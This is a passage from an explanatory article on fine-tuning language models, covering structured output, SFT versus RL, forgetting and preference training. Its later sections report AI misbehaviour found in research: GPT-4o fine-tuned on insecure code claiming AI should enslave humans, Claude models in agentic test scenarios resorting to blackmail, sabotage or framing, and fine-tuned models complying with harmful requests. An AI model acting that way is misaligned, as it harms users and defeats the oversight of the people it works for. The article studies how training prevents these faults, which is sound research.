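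Enforcing a schema may make very small models less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters 200 requests to schedule a meeting. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, every output already matched the schema and 91.5% were entirely correct. When Ray enforced the schema, only 48.0% were correct. Nearly all the new errors were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. In Ray's larger set of tests, though, enforcement made one of the three small models more accurate.

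So enforcing a format is usually safe if the model can reason before it has to comply. If every demonstrated answer is a bare JSON object, SFT may train the model to skip its reasoning, as the short medical answers did in the experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. A developer can avoid this by including the reasoning before the object in the demonstrations.

### Where demonstrations still help

A schema can require the total to be a number, but it can't make the model use the total after tax. The developer can state such a rule in the prompt, and demonstrations can show it. The small models in the relation-extraction study learned what their labels meant from demonstrations. Some errors in the Structured Output Benchmark may be of this kind, since a model can't predict that the reference answer is "American" and not "United States" until it has seen a few examples. Demonstrations would help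 less with the misreported age range, where the model needed to read the transcript more carefully. The demonstrations must also contain correct values, and Goh and Mueller found that public datasets often don't.

Training on demonstrations can also shorten prompts. *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li et al., 2025) collected about 40,000 schemas averaging almost 36,000 characters each. At roughly four characters per token, including a schema of that length in every prompt would add about 9 million tokens per thousand documents. After SFT, the model may know the fields well enough that the prompt can omit the schema, while the decoding software still enforces it. The saving is greatest if the schema rarely changes, since each change may require more training.

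Deciding when to call a tool takes judgment, which a grammar can't provide. Demonstrations can teach it, but only if they include cases where the model should not call a tool. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on data that included about 50,000 examples from tool-use datasets. The fine-tuned model called a tool in 98% of the test cases where one was suitable, but held back in only 25% of those where none was. The version they trained by RL scored 85% and 66% on the same tests. The demonstrations probably taught the fine-tuned model to call a tool whenever one was available. OpenAI's sample file of weather questions would have the same weakness if a developer used it alone, because every answer in it is a tool call.

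### Whether RL is needed

Small models can gain the most from training on formats because they follow written schemas less reliably. Two studies from 2025 used RL for this training.

Lu and colleagues turned to RL because they couldn't collect enough valid objects to use as demonstrations for their most complicated schemas. RL needs only the schema and a program that checks the output. Theirs gave partial credit according to how much of an object was correct, since a single missing bracket would otherwise earn the same score as nonsense. They compared the result with SFT, using two sets of tests:

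| Test and model | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following schemas, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Following schemas, Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Tool calls, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Tool calls, Llama 3.2 3B | 35.7% | 64.1% | 57.0% |

RL did better in three of the four comparisons, while SFT did better at tool calls with the smaller model. RL's advantage was especially large on rules that Lu and colleagues wrote in words inside the schema, such as how to encode text. On these rules, the larger model scored 78.7% after RL and 46.6% after SFT.

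Lu and colleagues didn't test constrained decoding, the obvious choice for many of these schemas. Training may still be useful for the most complicated ones. Many of the schemas came from the JSON Schema Store, an online collection, and the best system Geng and colleagues tested could handle only 38% of the schemas they took from there.

Lu and colleagues could also have tested SFT more fairly by training on the model's own valid outputs. Before any training, Llama 3.1 8B produced a valid object for 64% of the complex schemas in the test set. If it did equally well on the 9,241 complex schemas in the training set, one attempt at each would have given almost 6,000 valid demonstrations. Lu and colleagues say that generating examples by prompting didn't work at scale, but they don't report fine-tuning on the attempts that passed the checker, which is the comparison Li and Liu call for. The demonstrations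 would include too few of the hardest schemas, so RL might still have done better, but perhaps by less.

In *Think Inside the JSON*, Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn manufacturing records into JSON. They used RL on 20,000 examples, then SFT on another 10,000 that included reasoning. The model filled in an average of 62.4% of fields correctly, compared with 42.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.4% for the much larger DeepSeek R1.

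This shows that training can make a small model competitive on a narrow task, but it doesn't show that RL was necessary, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't test SFT alone. They could easily have done so, because they already had a correct object for every example, which they used to compute the RL reward. RL took 20 hours on eight GPUs, while SFT took 3 hours on one. They credit SFT with teaching unusual field names and rare cases, but they didn't test RL alone either.

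The strongest argument for RL in the two studies may be its side effects. Lu and colleagues also had their models solve MATH-500 mathematics problems and answer in JSON. Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.6% before training, 88.0% after RL and only 63.8% after SFT.

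## What else a model learns from the examples

The drop in mathematics scores that Lu and colleagues found after SFT was unintended. The SFT loss covers only the demonstrated answers to the demonstrated prompts, so it doesn't limit how the model's answers to other prompts can change.

A set of demonstrations fits more than one rule for doing the task. If every invoice in the training data is in pounds, a model that always writes "GBP" can reach the same loss as one that reads the currency from the invoice. The developer may not find out which rule the model learned until an invoice in euros arrives.

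### When the rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another. In their card game, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. The prompt includes the values of the face cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

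Suppose the cards are a jack, a 6, a 5 and a 3. In training, 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24 is a correct answer. The test rule counts a jack as 11, so the same sum comes to 25, and the model needs an answer such as (11 − 5) + 6 × 3. A model that reads the card values from the prompt has a chance of finding this, while a model that has learned "a jack is 10" doesn't. The two models would do equally well on the training examples.

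The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model chose among compass directions, such as "northeast", in training and among relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

Chu and colleagues gave a Llama model with 11 billion parameters some initial SFT, then continued from that point with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation. These are the scores under the changed rules:

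| Task | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of games solved, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were right. RL raised all four scores, while more SFT lowered them. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to come only from worse navigation. The model probably kept answering in compass directions.

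SFT also did badly when the rules stayed the same and only the images changed. When models trained on black cards played with red ones, SFT lowered the score from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL raised it to 41.2%. When models trained on routes in New York navigated in cities around the world, SFT lowered the score from 16.7% to 11.1%, while RL raised it to 77.8%.

The advantage of RL was small in the text card game, where even the better model failed 85% of the time. RL also allowed the model several attempts at each problem, with feedback from a checker after each one. Chu and colleagues found that RL improved the score under the changed rules by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but by only 0.5 with one. Some of RL's success may therefore come from the chance to correct mistakes.

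### Better examples

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and examined what the models did when they failed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right". In one test, the prompt told the model to write 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the correct moves succeeded 98% of the time with the original commands and never with the numbers.

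Lin and colleagues then built a version of the test in which the prompt specified new commands but the game accepted only the old ones. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that had been identical in every training example.

To prevent this, they replaced the four commands in each training example with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried demonstrations that included written-out reasoning. The success rates for Qwen were:

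| Training | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, faces count as 5 | Cards, faces count as 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% |
| With varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% |
| With reasoning | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% |
| With both | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with the commands but hardly helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues used. No card in the training data was worth more than 10, so that test introduced new numbers as well as a new rule. The model could apply a new value such as 5, but it could do the arithmetic with 11, 12 and 13 only after training on worked solutions.

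SFT with both improvements beat RL in every column, but the comparison makes SFT look better than it is. The reasoning in the examples came from a model that Lin and colleagues had already trained by RL on these tasks, so part of what SFT taught had first been learned through RL. Some of their RL runs were also weak. The Llama model they trained by RL solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles.

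Earlier comparisons were also unfair to SFT because RL typically trains a model on several of its own answers to each problem, while SFT often uses only one answer. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL with eight answers per problem raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem improved mathematics scores about as much as RL did, but it raised scores on the other tasks less.

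When Hou and colleagues trained a model with SFT on as many answers as RL had used, the two methods generalised about equally well. About 98,000 of the roughly 138,000 answers were wrong, but these still helped, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were right. The best mixture did better than RL, but 90% of its answers came from the RL-trained model and the rest from a larger model.

Hou and colleagues think more answers help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, identifying 138 in all, and found that larger datasets covered more of the uncommon ones. A model that has seen a problem solved in several ways is less likely to rely on a trick specific to one of them.

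Too little training can also look like a failure to generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but only a little on some tests of coding and science, and it had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the base model at all of these. Its science score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its coding score from 37.5% to 55.1%. Many scores fell at first and then recovered, so a developer who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that the training did not generalise.

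Overtraining did broad damage only when Ren and colleagues combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased. But Lin and colleagues' model followed new instructions less and less as training went on. The results probably differ because the examples do. A model can quickly learn a shortcut that gives short answers to a fixed prompt, but long solutions to varied problems are hard to reproduce without learning something about how to solve them.

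Ren and colleagues also found that SFT on solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the science score to 53.0%. The game contains no science, so the model probably learned more general habits from the reasoning, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models given the same kind of data wrote longer answers without reasoning much better. Even the strong model got worse at coding after SFT on a lower-quality set of mathematics solutions, with its score falling to 20.4%.

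These studies show that "SFT memorizes" is not a general law, but SFT on short answers to an unchanging prompt can still teach a model to ignore the prompt. Developers can largely prevent this, but they have to guess in advance what will change. If all of a company's demonstrations come from its London office, the model may write dates in the British format even when the prompt specifies New York. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, the model trained with RL handled changes that nobody had prepared it for. The replies used only text, so they don't address the image tests, and two of the three took their best demonstrations from models trained by RL.

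### Forgetting

Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a model loses much of its earlier ability while learning a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that the loss depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task:

distance = average, over prompts from the new task, of KL(base model ‖ fine-tuned model)

This would be useful if true, because a developer could estimate how much a model has forgotten without testing everything it used to do.

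Researchers used RL and SFT to train dozens of copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with different settings. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on six unrelated benchmarks. SFT could match RL on the new task only with much larger losses on those benchmarks. A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

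To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues studied a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to say whether a digit was even or odd. The network answered by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even one. They measured forgetting by how well the network still recognised clothing.

Suppose the network sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "9" with 0.2, where "4" and "8" both count as correct. The smallest change that makes it always right is to remove "9" and scale up the rest, which gives "4" a probability of 0.75 and "8" 0.25. RL tends towards this solution because it rewards "4" and "8" equally. The result of SFT depends on the labels. If all such pictures are labelled "8", SFT trains the network to replace its usual answer with one that is no more correct. The KL divergence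 of the new answers from the old ones is 0.22 for the smallest change and 1.61 for always answering "8".

Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the base model. The proof measures distance as KL(fine-tuned ‖ base), as in the example, but the best predictor of forgetting in their experiments is the reverse, KL(base ‖ fine-tuned). The direction matters little in the digit problem, where the two versions accounted for 93% and 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the network's parameters accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

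They tested the explanation by fine-tuning the network on the correct labels closest to its own outputs, which they could calculate for such a simple problem. With these labels, the network forgot less after SFT than after RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model did as well as RL. So the choice of demonstrations seems to matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. This is a reason to prefer answers close to the model's own, as in self-distillation.

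*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but the relationship between distance and forgetting was weaker. The correlation across its models and datasets was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. A developer could use the distance as a warning sign but shouldn't rely on it alone.

Plain SFT can also avoid much of the forgetting. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025) reported that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage while the model learned the new task about as well. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, November 2026) confirmed this in the settings other researchers had used to show that SFT causes forgetting. On one tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of earlier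 ability. In another setting, where RL had seemed clearly better, SFT matched it on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with SDFT, the self-distillation method described earlier, on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. For each method they chose the settings with the best combined result on new and old tasks. The figures are in percentage points:

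| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Loss of earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry questions | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam questions | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT and SDFT were about equally good on two of the three tasks. The exception was the bar exam, where a developer who could accept a loss of at most 3 points would gain only 7.3 points on the exam with SFT, compared with 18.5 with SDFT.

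These results count against the idea that a model has to train on its own answers to avoid forgetting. They don't refute the claim about distance, since smaller steps probably leave the model closer to where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings, so careless tuning may not explain all of the gap they found between SFT and RL.

Severe forgetting still happens. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. The paper points out that a single request, such as a mathematics problem to be answered in lowercase letters, can need both the trained ability and a general one. A model that has become better at mathematics but worse at following instructions fails such a request.

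A developer who looks only at the new task can easily choose the wrong settings. On the chemistry questions, choosing SFT settings by the chemistry score alone would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 points of earlier ability. Joshi and colleagues found no sign of this loss in the training loss or the size of the parameter changes, though they didn't report trying the KL divergence. Testing old abilities need not take many benchmarks. Three of them, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as the researchers' full set of nine.

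Most of the loss was in tasks where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution. Multiple-choice scores changed much less. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it seems to have lost, but no longer use it properly when it writes.

### Bad conduct from narrow examples

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves towards people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no opinions about people or AI.

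Betley and colleagues then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice for someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions, and smaller models showed the effect less or not at all. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50%.

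In the experiment's control examples, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a harmless purpose, such as teaching a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples gave almost no misaligned answers. Learning to write insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which depended on what the code implied about the assistant.

The original examples fit several rules. The assistant might be careless about security, it might want to harm this particular user, or it might be generally malicious. Only the first two are about code, but the loss doesn't favour them. The control examples also fit the rule that the assistant gives users what they ask for. A model that already behaves this way needs little change to fit them.

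A developer could easily miss this kind of damage. A test on more programming requests would show only insecure code, and most of the model's answers to other questions would still look normal. To detect it, the developer would have to ask varied, unrelated questions, several times each, before and after fine-tuning. Stating the purpose of unusual examples in the prompt would also help, as long as that purpose is true of the task.

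### Demonstrating good conduct

If a few thousand examples can make a model's general behaviour worse, other examples might improve it. An early large-scale attempt was *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. Its supervised stage began with a model trained to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. The researchers had it answer such a request, criticise its answer according to a written principle, and rewrite the answer. They repeated this with principles drawn from a list of sixteen, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model with RL.

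This meant that people no longer had to write a good answer to each harmful request. They wrote the principles, and the model used them to criticize and revise its own answers. But the final demonstrations contained only the revised answers, so the model did not learn to write the criticisms that explained why the first attempts were wrong.

In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI describe a method that includes the model's reasoning in the training examples. They give a reasoning model a request and the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the high-scoring ones. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune on the request, the reasoning and the answer, before a further stage of RL.

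The model can learn the policy from many examples even when the policy is removed, and recall it when needed, because the policy stays the same throughout. In the problem of the doctor and the scan, the demonstrations also rely on something the model can't see, but the scan is different for each patient.

OpenAI's o1 models, which had this training, refused harmful requests more reliably than GPT-4o and refused harmless ones less often. We can't tell from this comparison how much the reasons helped, since o1 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

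Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic have since tested the question more directly in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where it was working as an agent and could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They had Claude write thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on responses in which it did none of these things.

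This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, which made the model more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice. They removed the instructions before training. Finally, they tried a different kind of example, in which the model is not in a dilemma itself but advises a user who is. The rates below are averages over the three kinds of misconduct:

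| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice examples worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large, although they looked much less like the test. They also led to the best result on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test improved broader behaviour less reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

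These are the best available results on whether reasons help, and they suggest that reasons help a great deal. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, and so may the last step in producing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without that step, the rate of misaligned responses was 19%. A cleaner test would delete the explanations from the good responses and change nothing else.

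Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents instead of demonstrations. The documents discussed Anthropic's principles or told stories about AI systems that acted well, and training on a large set of them reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Documents taught the model the principles better than the same content rewritten as questions and answers. They suggest a reason similar to Schulman's, which is that the questions and answers may also teach the model to make things up.

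Reasoning in the examples does not by itself make a model behave better. After Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their models on long mathematics solutions, the models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after supplying an innocent purpose for the request in their reasoning. The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left the reasoning out. The examples taught the models to keep working on a problem until they had an answer, and none showed a model deciding that it shouldn't answer.

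## When people can rank answers but cannot write the best one

Most readers can tell which of two short stories is better, but few of them could write the better one. SFT seems a poor fit for such tasks, because it needs someone to write the answer. The usual case for training on comparisons instead goes like this:

1. Judges can tell which of two answers is better.
2. They cannot write the best answer themselves.
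3. A model that imitates written answers will be about as good as those answers, and no better.
4. Comparisons therefore carry information that demonstrations lack.

In the Berlin Wall example, SFT discouraged the true "In late 1989" more than the false "In October 1989". A judge who ranks the true answer above the false one provides the comparison that the demonstration lacked.

Comparing two answers gives at most one bit of information, and ranking nine gives at most about 18. A hundred-word demonstration gives far more, but much of that is about word choice rather than what makes the answer good.

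### Teaching a backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One task was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do a backflip. People know what a backflip looks like, but not how much force to apply at each joint from moment to moment.

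Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The robot moved about, and RL adjusted it to earn more of a predicted reward.
2. The software showed a person pairs of video clips of the robot, each one or two seconds long, and the person chose the better clip.
3. A reward model learned to predict the person's choices.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward and adds these up. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

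P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

A reward difference of 2 in A's favor gives A an 88% chance of being preferred, as in the reward models described in the first section. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers this chance to 84% and caps it at 95% however large the difference. Without this assumption, one mistaken choice on an obvious pair could badly distort the rewards.

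The researchers made 900 comparisons in less than an hour, after which the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. They also tried eight standard robot tasks, hiding each task's existing reward function from the learner. With 700 human comparisons per task, mostly from contractors, the robots did nearly as well as with ordinary RL on the true reward.

The results on Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the system never learned to finish the first level of Q*bert. People can recognise good play only if they see enough of it, and short clips of Q*bert are confusing to watch, which may explain the failure.

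People could demonstrate a backflip, at least on video. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) combined one video of the desired behaviour with human ratings to teach a Hopper robot to flip. In its tests, the comparison method managed only one backflip with 350 human judgments. Behaviour cloning couldn't have used the video directly, because it showed the robot's positions but not the commands that produced them. So people may be able to show what they want, but not in the form that supervised training needs.

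### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Stiennon and colleagues brought the method to language in 2020. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, and the demonstrations were summaries that the posters had written. They first used SFT to train a model on these summaries. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used RL to train the SFT model to score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

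Researchers measured how often people preferred a model's summary of a post to the one its poster wrote. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would win half the time. An SFT model with about 13 billion parameters won 43% of the time, while a model a tenth that size trained on comparisons won 61%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons still won about 65% of the time after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries.

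This fits the argument well, but the demonstrations were easy to beat. The posters were not trying to write the best possible summary, and people gave their summaries full marks for overall quality only 23% of the time. A fair comparison would have required as much labour on careful demonstrations as on the comparisons. The researchers say this would have been prohibitively expensive, since collecting the comparisons had already taken thousands of hours.

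Their results on news articles show how bad a reference summary can be. People rated the first three sentences of an article above its reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The researchers examined 20 cases where the preference was strong and found that 13 of the reference summaries omitted a key point and 10 added information that was not in the article. News sites had written these summaries as "highlights" for readers who could already see the headline. A competent writer with clear instructions could easily have avoided both faults.

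The same test also suggests that a model can beat the sources it imitates. T5, an older model trained with SFT on these reference summaries, outscored them with 5.92, although its summaries were almost exactly as long. It often copied from the article, which probably helped. A model can also do better than individual writers by leaving out mistakes they don't share, as with the clerks whose most common choices formed a consistent style.

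### From demonstrations to comparisons

In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to a general assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages:

| Stage | Prompts | What people provided |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13,000 | A written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers to each prompt |
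| RL | 31,000 | Nothing further |

People can produce comparisons quickly, since a ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. Training a reward model on human comparisons, then using it to train the language model with RL, became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

People preferred InstructGPT's answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time. This is a better test than the Reddit summaries because the same team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. The test still doesn't equalise the labour spent on each, and the contractors who judged the results had similar tastes to those who ranked the training answers. But people who had produced none of the training data showed similar preferences.

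The mix of prompts also suited comparisons. Writing of some kind made up 46% of them and brainstorming another 11%, while classification and extraction together made up about 5%. The result might have been quite different for a company that mostly needs to extract data from invoices.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that the SFT loss was a poor guide to quality. Their SFT models started to overfit after one pass through the data, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations. But people's ratings kept improving with more training, so the researchers made 16 passes.

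Meta relied even more heavily on comparisons the next year. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the developers stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. They had compared 180 human-written answers with answers from their SFT model and found that the model's answers were "often competitive" with the human ones. They moved their annotation budget to comparisons and collected about 1.4 million, or more than 50 for every demonstration.

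The check was small, and Meta published no scores from it, but the reasoning behind the decision is sound. If a model's answers are already as good as the writers', training it on more of their answers will not raise its average quality much, though they might still cover new kinds of request. Meta also found that results differed markedly depending on which vendor supplied the demonstrations, so other writers might have stayed ahead of the model for longer.

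The comparisons were less informative when the answers were close in quality. Annotators marked whether the better answer was significantly, slightly or negligibly better. On helpfulness, Meta's reward model predicted their choice for 81% of the pairs with a significant difference, but only 55% of those with a negligible one. Annotators also agreed with one another less on close pairs. Judging therefore becomes harder as a model improves, unless the judges see answers that still differ in some important way.

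### Doctors who could describe a better answer than they wrote

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, is a more recent test of whether people can write the best answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion adds or subtracts points. A reply might gain points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose them for recommending an unsafe dose.

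OpenAI also asked doctors to write replies, and those who wrote without a model's help scored lower than the models. Doctors who started from the answers of September 2024 models could improve them, but by April 2025 they could no longer improve the answers of the newest models, GPT-4.1 and o3. On the full benchmark, o3 scored 0.60, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had scored 0.32.

Whether experts can write a better answer than the model depends on how good the model is. In 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues asked people to make small improvements to summaries, other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes asking annotators to choose the better of two answers and then encouraging them to improve it. The edited answer ranked above both originals. By spring 2025, the advantage from human editing had disappeared on medical conversations,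 at least by HealthBench's measure.

The measure has serious limits, though. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors do not usually answer patients in long chat messages. Doctors may also write less than models do. In *WHBench* (2026), a separate test on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers were 200 to 500 words long.

A list of criteria can favour a longer answer even when a shorter one is more useful. Suppose a reply gets 10 points for telling the patient to go to hospital and 2 points for each of five pieces of background information. A doctor who writes only "Go to hospital now" gets 10 points out of 20. A model that gives the same advice among five paragraphs of background gets all 20, although a frightened patient might miss it.

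HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 cases, is meant to correct for this. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as a test of replies to clinicians' own questions, with physician-written criteria for each case and a score that accounts for the reply's length.

The grader can also be wrong. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to decide whether each reply met each criterion, and reported that it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 items and got a score of 0.707, almost the same as OpenAI's 0.709. The score averages the F1 for "met" and "not met", so perfect agreement would give 1 and guessing would give at most about 0.5. This agreement is respectable but far from perfect. The check also covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share, and left out the criteria that apply to a single conversation,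 which are the majority.

HealthBench shows that doctors working under ordinary conditions did not write what other doctors had said a good reply should contain, but it doesn't show that they were unable to. OpenAI could test this by giving doctors the criteria and plenty of time. If the doctors then scored higher than the models, they would have lacked time and instructions rather than ability, and a developer could still pay for good demonstrations.

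### Why a separate judge helps

DPO trains a model directly on comparisons, which is much simpler than training a reward model first. If the comparisons contain the information the model needs, it isn't obvious why developers should add the extra step. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same model, then investigate why they don't in practice.

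The proof uses the fact that any language model can also serve as a reward model. Its score for an answer is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities:

r(answer) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … = log p(answer | x)

Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the scoring rules that language models can represent in this way, and that training always finds the best fit. The direct route picks the language model whose scores best predict the comparisons. The two-stage route picks the best-fitting reward model, which must have the same scores, since it minimises the same loss over the same set of rules. RL then has to turn the scores back into a language model. With a bonus for keeping answers varied, the best possible result of RL is

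p(answer | x) = exp(r(answer)) / sum of exp(r) over all answers

If r is the logarithm of a probability, exp(r) is that probability, so RL produces the same model as direct training.

For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and judges prefer A 75% of the time. The direct route gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25, because a ratio of 3 to 1 best predicts the judges' choices. The two-stage route gives A a reward that is higher than B's by log 3, or about 1.10, and RL turns this difference back into a ratio of 3 to 1.

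Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as DPO normally does. The two-stage route also can't add any human information, because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from the original comparisons, and its scores for new answers are only predictions.

Yet the two-stage route did better in experiments on the Reddit summaries, using models with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used DPO for both routes, with the same starting SFT model and the same settings. In the direct version, they trained the model on the human comparisons. In the two-stage version, the SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the SFT model on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version led by about 10 to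 12 percentage points, whether the researchers used all the human comparisons or only a fraction of them. A further round with the reward model also improved a model that had already been trained directly on the same comparisons.

They considered five explanations and found that none was enough:

| Possible explanation | Why it falls short |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers are more useful to train on | The reward model's labels for them contain no new human information |
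| The direct route fails to keep the model near its starting point | Both versions used the same restraint, and the gap remained |
| The extra answers make the best solution easier to find | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | The reward model still helped when all the data came from one SFT model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining too |

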